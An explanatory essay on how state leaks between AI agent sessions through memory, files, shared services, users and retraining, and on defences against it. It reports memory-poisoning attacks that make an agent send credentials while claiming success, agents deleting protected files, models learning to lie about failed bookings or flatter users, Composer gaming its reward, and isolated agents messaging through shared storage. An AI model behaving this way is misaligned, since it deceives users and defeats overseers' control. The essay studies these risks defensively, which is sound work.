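Keeping each project's memory separate would deal with the scenarios that Dabas and colleagues tested, since every biased memory came from private life and every task from work. It doesn't require judging whether a memory is relevant, which their filter struggled to do. It helps less with a preference that starts within the project. If the bookkeeper once asks for a quick check of a small invoice, that request is stored in the payments project and may still affect how a large invoice is checked.

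A company with many users also has to keep their entries apart. The search for relevant entries does not do this, because the closest match in meaning may belong to someone else. SSGM would check the reader's permissions and the entry's age during retrieval. In its rule for reading, the software passes an entry *m* to the model only if

*m* is among the *K* closest matches, the user may read *m*, and *w*(*m*) ≥ θ

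Here *w*(*m*) is a freshness score, and θ is the lowest score the operator accepts.

### Expiry and the spread of copies

Lam and colleagues take their freshness score from earlier work on memory decay:

*w* = exp( −(*t* / η)^κ )

The variable *t* is the time since the system last used the entry. The operator chooses η, which sets how long entries last, and κ, which sets whether they fade early or late. With η = 30 days, κ = 2 and a threshold of 0.1, an unused entry expires after about 45 days.

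If the expiry period restarts each time a memory entry is used, a helpful entry stays available as long as people need it, but a harmful one also survives if the software retrieves it often. A fixed lifetime from the date of writing would remove both, and the user would have to reconfirm whatever is still true.

Neither rule works well if the assistant copies an entry before it expires. Suppose the software retrieves each copy of a false entry with probability 0.3 per session, and the assistant copies a retrieved entry into a new one 20 per cent of the time. Each existing copy also has a probability *d* of deletion per session. If these events are independent, the expected number of copies changes as follows:

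copies next session = copies now × (1 + 0.3 × 0.2 − *d*) = copies now × (1.06 − *d*)

The numbers are illustrative, but they show how much depends on a small difference in *d*:

| Deletion probability *d* | Change per session | Expected copies after 50 sessions, from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6% | 1,842 |
| 0.05 | +1% | 164 |
| 0.06 | none | 100 |
| 0.10 | −4% | 13 |
| 0.20 | −14% | fewer than 1 |

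At *d* = 0.05 the copies double in about 70 sessions. At *d* = 0.10 they halve in about 17.

The average can mislead an operator who looks at only a few stores. If a store starts with one copy and *d* is 0.05, deletion has an 82 per cent chance of eventually removing every copy. In the remaining 18 per cent of stores, the number keeps growing. An operator who checked five stores could easily find all five clean and conclude that the expiry rule works.

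An entry can still do harm while the number of copies is shrinking. At *d* = 0.10, the software puts the original entry or one of its copies into a context 7.5 times on average before the last one disappears, and one retrieval may be enough to cause harm if the entry gives a false bank account.

Faster expiry also deletes good entries, so it may be better to reduce copying. If the assistant copied retrieved entries only 10 per cent of the time, the number of copies would fall even at *d* = 0.05, halving in about 34 sessions. Giving each copy the original's expiry date would also help, because a chain of copies could then not last longer than the first entry.

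Real stores differ from this model. Many merge duplicates, and because the software retrieves only a few entries at a time, copies of the same entry can displace one another. Both effects would slow the growth. But an entry relevant to many tasks may be retrieved in far more than three sessions in ten.

### Why reading the entries is not enough

Users can review what an assistant remembers. Claude lists its memories by topic, and ChatGPT may show the sources that contributed to a reply, though OpenAI cautions that the list may be incomplete. Users who review these entries can catch obvious errors, such as an old address. The bookkeeper would probably recognise the holiday preference, but she might not foresee that it could change a backup setting.

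Poisoned entries can look even more ordinary. Pan and colleagues describe an airline-booking agent that retrieved five memories. One looked odd but did no harm. Another looked routine but contained an attacker's payment address, and the agent sent the user's credentials there while reporting a successful booking. To find the memory responsible, the researchers had to change each one and see whether the agent behaved differently.

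Their system, DriftGuard, does this in advance. The researchers take a recorded task and stop just before the agent acts. They rewrite one of the retrieved memories to remove anything suspicious, then let the agent continue once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one. They compare the two runs to see whether the agent's next action changed, whether a successful attack or a policy breach disappeared, and whether a failed task succeeded.

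They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority answer. They then train a small model on many such results to predict the four answers using only what is available before the agent acts. In live use, this model gives each memory four probabilities. If the highest reaches a set threshold, a larger model rewrites the memory before the agent reads it.

DriftGuard lowered the success rate of all three kinds of poisoning to between 3 and 6 per cent on every set of tasks. A language model that read the memories and looked for problems left it at 9 to 20 per cent. DriftGuard was also faster, adding 1.5 seconds per task compared with 8.5 for the language model.

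DriftGuard raises many false alarms, however. In one detection test, only about 4 per cent of the retrieved memories were harmful. At a setting that flags one in ten harmless memories, DriftGuard caught 55 per cent of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 memories, it would flag about 23 harmful and 96 harmless ones, so four in five alarms would be false. False alarms are easier to tolerate when memories are rewritten rather than deleted, because the useful part of a memory should survive. But when the researchers set the threshold so low that nearly every memory was rewritten, the agents completed far fewer tasks.

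Pan and colleagues changed one memory at a time, so DriftGuard may miss several entries that are harmful only in combination. They tested its defence only against deliberate poisoning, and they don't claim that it will work against new kinds of attack. Because DriftGuard looks for changes in the agent's actions, it might also catch a travel preference that leads the assistant to skip a safeguard, but this hasn't been tested.

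### Rolling the store back

Deleting a bad entry leaves behind any copies of it and any later entries based on it. An operator who has kept dated versions of the store can restore one from before the bad entry arrived. This removes the bad entry and everything derived from it, but also every good entry added since that date.

SSGM would avoid some of that loss by keeping a permanent log of the original observations alongside the active memory that the agent uses and can rewrite. The software periodically corrects the active memory against the log. In the spicy food example, the log would still contain the words "mild spicy food".

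Lam and colleagues prove that correcting the memory periodically limits distortion. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, then *T* rewrites can add an error of up to *T*ε. If the software corrects the memory after every *N* rewrites, the error stays below about *N*ε, plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. With ε = 0.002, 200 rewrites could add an error of 0.4, but correcting after every 20 would keep it to about 0.04.

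The proof assumes that each correction brings the memory close to the truth, which is the hard part to achieve. A log of everything the assistant read includes the false invoice, so rebuilding the memory from that log would restore the false account number. The operator first has to mark the invoice as an untrusted source, which is possible only if the log records where each observation came from.

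A permanent log also conflicts with deletion requests. If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to forget an observation, it remains in the log, and the next correction could restore it. The operator would need to remove it from the log too, or at least prevent the software from using it again.

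## State left in files, shared services and people

Wiping the memory store leaves external state in place. A system with no memory of its own can still act on its past if it changes something outside itself and later reads the change. Suppose a bakery uses an assistant to post on social media, order supplies and maintain a folder of recipes and price lists. Even if the bakery turns memory off and starts a new session every morning, the assistant will find yesterday's price list in the folder, yesterday's orders in the supplier's system and the overnight replies to yesterday's post.

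### A cart that needs one bit

In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) studied this effect in simple learning agents. They call it stigmergy, a term from biology for the way the results of an insect's work prompt further work. People do something similar when they put a book by the door to remind themselves to take it.

In one of their test problems, a cart must fetch a load and bring it back. The smallest version has three places in a row, which I will call Unload, Middle and Load. The cart starts at Unload and earns its reward when it returns there with the load. It can sense where it is but not whether it is loaded, and its rule is memoryless, so each move depends only on what it senses at that moment.

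No fixed rule of this kind works, because the cart has to go right at Middle on the way out and left on the way back, and Middle looks the same both times. If the cart always goes left there, it never reaches Load, and if it always goes right, it reaches Load but then moves between Load and Middle forever. If it picks a direction at random, with equal odds, it will finish eventually, but it needs eight moves on average, compared with four for the direct trip.

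Now add a switch outside the cart that holds one bit, either 0 or 1. The cart can read the switch and change it as it moves:

| Place | Switch | What the cart does |
|---|---|---|
| Unload | Either | Sets the switch to 1 and goes right |
| Middle | 1 | Goes right |
| Load | Either | Sets the switch to 0 and goes left |
| Middle | 0 | Goes left |

The cart now finishes in four moves, although its rule is still memoryless. Resetting the cart halfway would make no difference, because it stores nothing. Flipping the switch while the cart is at Middle would send it the wrong way.

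Peshkin and colleagues let their agents learn how to use the bit. In a version with five places, two learning algorithms usually found the shortest trip, which took nine steps because changing the bit took a step. The researchers then added a second loading place, where the cart picked up the wrong load and received a penalty. One algorithm still came close to the best possible result, but the other did not. *The act of remembering* (2020) found that agents learn to use external memory well when it has a suitable structure. Both papers conclude that with enough external memory, the best memoryless rule can do as well as any rule with internal memory.

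A language model that can read and write files is in much the same position as the cart, and a shared folder holds far more than one bit.

### Traces left by accident

The cart had special actions for changing its memory. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such actions in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. The agents searched a 13-by-13 grid for a goal and earned a reward only for reaching it. The researchers measured an agent's internal memory by its number of adjustable weights.

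Without a visible path, the simplest agents needed at least 256 weights per action to reach the goal. When the researchers marked the shortest path on the grid, agents with fewer weights reached the goal reliably. In another test, each agent left a trail that gradually faded. An agent with 256 weights per action that could see its own trail earned at least as much reward as a larger agent without a trail. The reward did not encourage the agents to leave a trail or follow it.

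Martin and colleagues call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that the agent made some different observation earlier. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page. When she later sees the fold, she knows that she has already seen the page unfolded. In symbols, observation *o* is an artifact of an earlier observation *o′* if

P( *o′* occurred earlier | *o* now ) = 1

A proof shows that if a history contains an artifact, the agent can drop at least one observation from that history without losing any information about what it will observe next, because the environment supplies what is missing.

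These agents were tiny, and the researchers could not get a standard neural-network agent to learn well with the fading trail. So the experiments don't show how often language models rely on traces they left by accident, but they do show why a ban on writing notes may not be enough. If the bakery's assistant leaves a half-finished file called "new prices", the next session may infer that prices are being raised and finish the job, even though nobody left it an instruction.

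### Replies that become the next input

In 2024, Alexander Pan and his co-authors described a similar loop in language models that act on the world and then read the response. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts two findings from that work. When GPT-4 wrote tweets to maximize engagement, the tweets became more toxic. In another task, an agent based on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to get more of its work done.

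Pan's group called this in-context reward hacking. The system gets better at its assigned goal but causes harm along the way, and its weights never change.

Wan and colleagues write the loop in three steps. Let *u* be the user's instruction, *o* the latest observation, *a* the action and *s* the state of the world:

*a*ₜ = model( *u*, *o*ₜ )

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*( *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ )

*o*ₜ₊₁ = *O*( *s*ₜ₊₁ )

The model acts on the instruction and the latest observation. The action changes the world through *T*, and *O* determines what the model observes next. Reward hacking has occurred if people would judge the later behaviour more helpful but less safe than the first action.

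A feedback loop can continue through a series of resets when the information that drives it is stored outside the session. Suppose a bakery's AI assistant posts a joke about a rival and gets ten times the usual number of replies. The next morning, a new session with no memory of writing the joke reads those replies, finds that mockery attracts attention and writes a sharper one.

Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet test on four older models. Toxicity rose over successive attempts in 55 per cent of runs with GPT-3.5, 69 per cent with Qwen2.5, 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 85 per cent with Llama 3.1. With no trend, it would rise in about half the runs, so the effect was small for GPT-3.5 and much larger for the others. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to score engagement, so the results don't show how a real audience would affect the posts.

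Their remedy is applied to each action before it is carried out. The model first lists safety constraints that the user did not mention, then writes several candidate posts and combines or rewrites them to find a safer one. If every candidate breaks the constraints, the system stops. This reduced the share of runs with rising toxicity to 37 per cent for GPT-4 and to between 43 and 53 per cent for the other models. The bakery could also break the loop by keeping the replies away from the session that writes posts, but the assistant could not then learn that customers dislike a new product.

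### Messages that outlast their sessions

Agents can also leave text for one another. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through shared storage, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*.

Ending a session does not clear what it wrote elsewhere. A message that a ten-minute session leaves in shared storage stays there until someone deletes it, and any later session with access can read it.

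### Users who carry text between sessions

People also carry state between sessions. An employee at the bakery might paste yesterday's conversation into a new chat to avoid explaining everything again. This restores the old context, including any mistake the reset should have removed. Software that isolates sessions can't easily prevent this, because users are supposed to supply text.

Some users carry text between sessions to preserve a chatbot's persona. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes people who believed that a chatbot had "awakened" as a particular persona. They shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out such a persona in a new chat. They also made "spores", which are collections of text that serve as handoff notes by describing one persona in enough detail for it to continue elsewhere.

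Users can also carry the text from one company's model to another's. Lopez found that users often transferred a persona this way, in many cases at the chatbot's suggestion. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes users who copied chatbot text into replies to other accounts so that two AIs could talk, and quotes one who joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". Some users also published texts hoping they would enter the training data of later models.

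Lopez's evidence is observational. She searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mainly on Reddit. People who post about their chatbot are not a representative sample of users, and she could not count those who tried a seed once and lost interest. She also tried a few seeds herself, and about half produced the kind of persona she was looking for, but she ran too few trials to establish a reliable success rate.

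Even with a reliable success rate, we couldn't tell how far seeds spread, because nobody has measured how many other people each successful user gets to try one. If half of all attempts succeed and every successful user passes the seed on, the number of users grows only when each one gets more than two others to try it.

Pasted text may also affect some models less than others. Most of the cases Lopez found began with ChatGPT 4o, and activity declined noticeably in August 2025, when OpenAI temporarily retired that model. Users attributed the surge in activity to ChatGPT's new ability to remember past chats, but Lopez notes that the surge began before the feature's official release on 10 April. The timing suggests that the model's weights mattered as well as any stored text, though it can't separate their effects.

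A commenter on Lopez's post objected that comparing personas to parasites ignores what users believe, since someone who thinks a persona is a conscious being in trouble may spread its text out of kindness. Lopez agreed that many users have good motives, but replied that a persona can still act as a parasite if it harms them. Users' motives matter for choosing controls because, if they want to preserve a persona, a company that blocks its text may only send them to a competitor. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, calls the discussion up to that point fairly descriptive and asks what the comparison predicts.

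### Listing and limiting the places a session can write

An operator first needs a list of the places where a session can leave something behind. For the bakery, the list would include the shared folder, the social media account, the supplier's ordering system and the customers who receive messages.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends that the software around the model keep a log that the agent can't modify. The log should record every transfer between the context, the stored history, memory and the outside environment, including where the content came from. If a strange instruction turned up in the price list, the bakery could then trace which session wrote it and what that session had read.

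An inventory fails if it misses a place where a session can leave state. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that an attacker could steer an agent towards a channel that the log does not cover. A session can also create new places, such as a shared document or a scheduled task. The operator should therefore base the inventory on what the agent's permissions allow, because a list of what past sessions did would miss anything new.

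Capable agents may search for gaps themselves. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Axios that relying solely on secure test environments is a "losing battle" (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). She expects agents to be much more capable within six months and thinks they will keep looking for gaps unless their motivations change.

Giving sessions read-only access by default leaves fewer places to check for state they left behind. A session that answers customers' questions about allergens needs to read the recipes but not edit them. The software has to enforce this limit. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents' instruction files in which 84 to 96 per cent of the security rules had no matching control in the software.

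Read-only access is not an option for tasks that change something, such as posting or ordering. Reading can also leave a trace, such as a "last viewed" time, which two sessions could use as a covert channel.

### Starting from a fresh copy of the workspace

The operator can also give every session a fresh copy of the workspace and discard it at the end. The unfinished price list would then disappear overnight, but this only helps if the master copy is clean.

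Some systems return to an earlier copy mid-job when the agent makes a mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes software that deletes files the agent created after the saved point and restores earlier versions of files it changed. The paper warns that this does not undo emails already sent.

A restore can also miss state on the server running the model. Shah and Kathrotia describe a test in which the server kept cached intermediate calculations after the agent had abandoned a line of work. The abandoned text was no longer in the request, but the leftover calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. Shah and Kathrotia expect this problem mainly on servers that hold a conversation open between turns, and less in ordinary prompt caches.

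*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together but deliberately keeps information from earlier attempts, so that the agent can avoid repeating a mistake. That information also belongs in the inventory, because a false lesson in it would survive the restore.

Restoring an agent can cause new harm. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a point before the payment, so the agent sends the money again. Banks often catch repeated requests by their reference number, but the restored agent generates a new number, so the bank treats the second request as a separate payment.

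Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The trials used one model and one coding tool, but the researchers also found reports of repeated actions or similar problems in 12 agent frameworks.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the state that the software restores. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log. If the agent tries to repeat a payment, the software would return the earlier result without paying again. If the recipient has changed, the software would block the request until someone explicitly approves a new line of work. They had not yet tested an implementation, and they warn that the second model could misjudge a request or be manipulated by an attack.

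There is still little research on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems and concludes that operators still have to reconcile effects that have already reached outside services. Before a restored session places an order, the bakery would have to ask the supplier which orders it had already received.

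It is easier to hold outgoing actions until someone or something has checked them. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which this reduced irreversible mistakes. The bakery could queue its orders and send them once a day, but the delay would not suit an urgent delivery or a live conversation with a customer.

### Credentials that expire

A password in a file is also persistent state, because a later session that finds it can use it to log in. If the assistant instead gets a credential that expires after an hour, a copy left in a shared folder will no longer work the next morning.

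Letting a credential expire after an hour doesn't undo what a session has already done with it. In that hour, the assistant could set up a weekly flour order that continues for years. So the operator also has to limit what the credential allows, for example by permitting single orders but not recurring ones.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can bring back credentials it has already used. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a manager's one-time approval to delete a customer's data. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to the moment when it had the approval but had not used it, then tells it to delete someone else's data. In their tests, a server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted the reused approval both times. A server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one.

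The list must also survive the restore. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for Vault, a widely used program for storing credentials, in which a single-use credential reappeared after someone restored the database from a saved copy.

### Reviewing what is kept

If each session's workspace disappears, someone has to decide which files to copy into the next session. The simplest method is to compare the files with the copy from the start of the session and approve each change. This works well for the bakery's price list because it is short and the owner knows it by heart.

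Longer files are harder to judge. Automated tests help with code, but Shah and Kathrotia note that code can pass its tests and still contain a security flaw. A reviewer can use the log of transfers to find anything based on a stranger's email or web page and look at it more closely.

The number of files kept matters as much as how carefully a reviewer checks each one. Suppose one kept file in 100 contains a harmful leftover, and the reviewer catches nine out of ten of these. Out of 1,000 files, the reviewer will miss one harmful leftover on average, and every later session that opens that file may act on it. Keeping only 100 files would reduce the expected number missed to 0.1.

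Review also covers only what the operator controls. The bakery can delete an offensive post and remove a persona text from its own folder, but it can't delete the copy a customer saved on her phone.

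## When live use changes the weights

Even if an operator wiped the memory store and the workspace after every session, sessions could still influence one another through training on live use. If a developer trains on conversations in which some users rewarded a habit, the next version can show that habit with all users.

### How separate sessions add up

Suppose a company runs a homework tutor for schools. A pupil asks for help with an equation, and the tutor gives the answer without explaining it. The pupil clicks thumbs-up because the homework is finished. That click can affect other pupils in four steps:

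1. The company stores the conversation and its rating.
2. It removes conversations that it may not use or does not want.
3. It trains the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.
4. It tests the new version and releases it to every school.

The new version keeps no record of the pupil, and no session ever read another's context. But if thousands of pupils reward quick answers, the next version will probably explain less, even to a pupil who has never rated anything. With *W*ₜ for the weights of version *t*, *D*ₜ for the data the company keeps from its sessions, and *W*₀ for the weights from which training starts:

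*D*ₜ = filter( sessions run with *W*ₜ )

*W*ₜ₊₁ = train( *W*₀, *D*ₜ )

The company can start training from the current version or go back to an earlier base model. Going back resembles a context reset because it discards the later training. But the data still come from sessions with the current version, so they can carry its habits into the new one, much as a handoff note can.

### How often the weights change

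Most developers retrain at intervals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in about a year. But Cursor, which makes a code editor, can release a new version of its coding model Composer every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026.

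A model could also adjust its own weights as it runs, with no separate release. Two experimental systems come close to this. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes extracting written lessons from deployed sessions, training them into the weights and redeploying the model in a loop. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested small models that learn overnight from the day's work. As of late 2026, there is no good public evidence that any widely used assistant rewrites its own weights while running. Some agents, such as those in *Learning on the Job* (2026), learn from feedback by storing notes while their weights stay frozen.

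### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

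A made-up example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share *u* of the total reward, then:

honest reply: 0.8(1 − *u*) + 0.4*u* = 0.8 − 0.4*u*

flattering reply: 0.5(1 − *u*) + 0.9*u* = 0.5 + 0.4*u*

The honest reply scores higher until *u* reaches 0.375. Suppose three changes each shift 0.13 of the total towards signals that favour the flattering reply as much as ratings do. Any one change alone leaves the honest reply well ahead, 0.75 to 0.55, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead, 0.656 to 0.644, and training then favours flattery.

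OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it:

| Check | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good | No release test measured sycophancy |
| Expert testers who talked to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off | Nobody explicitly named sycophancy as the problem |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like it | The measures could not show that the replies had become too agreeable |

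OpenAI gave the update's good trial results more weight than its testers' unease. But the trial counted thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, and the update had just trained the model to earn them, so the good results were weak evidence that the replies had improved.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and recognised the problem by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to each context. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

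OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good. It also planned to add an extra trial phase for volunteers in some cases.

### An earlier warning from simulated users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed how training on ratings could go wrong. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Language models played the users and rated each conversation good or bad. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the retrained model, and repeated the process.

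In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The simulated user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, because those users rewarded encouragement.

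Few real users would reward advice that encourages harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2 per cent. The model still learned to give those users such advice, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It could distinguish the two groups using background details in the conversation, such as signs of dependence on the chatbot. Treating the groups differently earned the highest total reward.

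The model needed no memory of these users, because training had linked certain cues to a harmful reply. A new user who showed the same cues would get that reply even in a fresh, fully isolated session. The harm is also easy to miss. If a model gives harmful replies to only 2 per cent of its users, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13 per cent chance of seeing none of them.

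The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in safety examples, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model switched from lying to subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking.

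The experiment used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. They found similar harms in larger models, with up to 27 billion weights. The GPT-4o update later showed that ratings from real users can help make a model more agreeable. OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable users, so that part of the result still rests on simulations.

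### Cursor's two reward problems

Cursor trains Composer on how programmers respond to its output. For each new version, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts the responses into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs its tests. If the tests show no significant decline, it releases the new version.

In a comparison on live users, this training increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28 per cent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent. Jackson and colleagues work for the company and give no margins of error, so these figures show a modest benefit at best.

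Cursor also describes two cases of reward hacking. In one, Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the example then never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Asking is useful when a request is unclear, but the reward never pushed the model back towards editing, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply. Cursor's monitoring caught the fall, and the company changed the reward.

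Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. The argument is persuasive for faults that appear quickly, and most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour. But if a skipped test lets through a fault that appears a week later, Cursor could have released 33 more versions by then.

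### Users who thank a model for failing

Live users also can't correct a failure they don't notice or are too polite to mention. Kongsilp tested what such feedback does to a model over time. Each model did 30 tasks a day for simulated users, and a judge then chose which attempts the model should learn from overnight. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model that otherwise stays fixed. Kongsilp did 127 runs, each lasting between 14 days and a year.

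Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp also built a separate judge that read only the request and the user's reaction. One version of this judge counted a user politely giving up as a success. Three of the five models that relied on that version collapsed after learning from such cases on the first night.

A later version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five models stayed close to the best achievable result for two weeks. By day 60 they had fallen to the level of the self-judging models because, although they were learning from real successes, the filtering left too few of them.

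In a customer-service test, the customers could see the conversation but not the database that the model was supposed to change. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. A judge that was better at reading reactions would not have helped, because the customers didn't know that anything had gone wrong.

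Across 97 of the 14-day runs in a simulated shop, models did worse when more of their training examples came from failed attempts. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. The models were very small and trained on few examples a day, so a few bad examples mattered far more than they would in a model trained on millions of conversations.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

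Training a model only on conversations that do not show a bad habit may not remove the habit. In work published in *Nature* in 2026, Alex Cloud and his co-authors showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal or person and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. After filtering the results, they trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of them. A control student learned from numbers written by a model without the instruction.

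When the researchers used Donald Trump as the trait, a student based on the Qwen model named him in about 78 per cent of its answers about its favourite politician, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the teacher's numbers from the control's, so a filter that looks for suspicious data would find little.

The effect varies widely. Another model, Ministral, showed almost none, and some Qwen students named the chosen animal less often than the control did.

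Transfer also depends on how similar the teacher and student are. In the original experiments, traits transferred only when the two shared a starting model or behaved very similarly. Later evidence on number sequences is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found weak transfer from Qwen to Llama. The Llama student named cats as its favourite in a few per cent of answers, while Qwen students trained on the same data did so in 57 to 80 per cent. The same paper cites research in which traits passed between model families through ordinary text.

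Training on conversations from live use often meets the condition of a shared starting model. The old version wrote the responses in every stored conversation, and the new version may start from the same base model.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a trait survives repeated retraining. They gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. They then trained another fresh copy on numbers from the first copy, and continued for ten generations. The model given the preference mentioned owls in every test answer, the first copy in 55.6 per cent and the tenth in 21.1 per cent, a relative loss of about 10 per cent per generation after the first. The untreated base model never mentioned owls. Starting from clean weights each time slowed the trait's spread but did not remove the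 trait, because the training data carried it forward.

Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because many of the teacher's outputs passed the filter, so these rates do not predict what would happen with a typical teacher. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift towards the trait.

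All these researchers planted the trait on purpose and trained on the teacher's output alone. Real conversations also contain users' words, and nobody has measured how strongly traits pass through such conversations. Still, a company that withdraws a faulty version has good reason to keep that version's replies out of later training, even those that look normal.

### Why deletion comes too late

If the pupil's parents delete the conversation about the equation, the company can remove the text and the rating, but the weights that it has already trained stay the same. A single training step shows why. Let *g*₁ to *g*ₙ be the adjustments that training calculates from *n* conversations, and let η set the size of the step:

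*W*₁ = *W*₀ − η( *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ )

Deleting conversation 2 does not remove *g*₂ from *W*₁. If the company had saved *g*₂, it could have reversed this adjustment exactly, but only before the next training step. That step starts from *W*₁, so all its adjustments depend slightly on conversation 2. To remove the influence completely, the company must return to *W*₀ and repeat the training without that conversation.

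Removal is easier when a company stores the weight changes from one pupil's lessons in a separate adapter, because deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly. Deleting it also erases everything useful that the tutor learned about how to help that pupil.

### Choosing what enters training

Consent has to come before training, but a user who refuses only keeps their own conversations out of the training data. A school that refuses on behalf of its pupils still receives the next version of its AI tutor, with whatever habits pupils at other schools rewarded.

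A delay between collecting feedback and training on it gives people time to withdraw consent and lets later consequences appear. The tutor's company could wait for the next test and count an explanation as good only if the pupil can solve a similar equation on it. This would correct for pupils who reward quick answers.

The drawback of delay is that the data come from an older version of the model. Cursor prefers feedback on the version it is currently training, and Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Delay therefore suits periodic retraining better than a five-hour cycle.

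### Comparing, releasing and withdrawing versions

A frozen version keeps the same weights until the operator replaces it. A school that has checked the tutor could stay on that version for the whole year, which would avoid new faults but miss corrections to old ones.

Frozen versions also make slow drift visible. Suppose each update makes the tutor 0.3 per cent less likely to explain its answers, and the company investigates any fall of more than 1 per cent. If the company compares every version with the same frozen one, it investigates after the fourth update. If it compares each version only with the one before, it never investigates, even though the tutor is almost 9 per cent less likely to explain its answers after 30 updates, which take about six days at Cursor's fastest pace.

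The comparison should include measures the company did not use as rewards, such as pupils' test results, because training can raise ratings without improving the teaching. For the same reason, people who know what good behaviour looks like should be able to stop a release even if it scores well.

In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users and extends it to more only if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a fault can harm, but each stage has to last long enough for the fault to appear. OpenAI took two days after the full release to recognise the sycophancy. At one release every five hours, nine more versions could follow in that time, and the company would then have to work out which version was the last good one.

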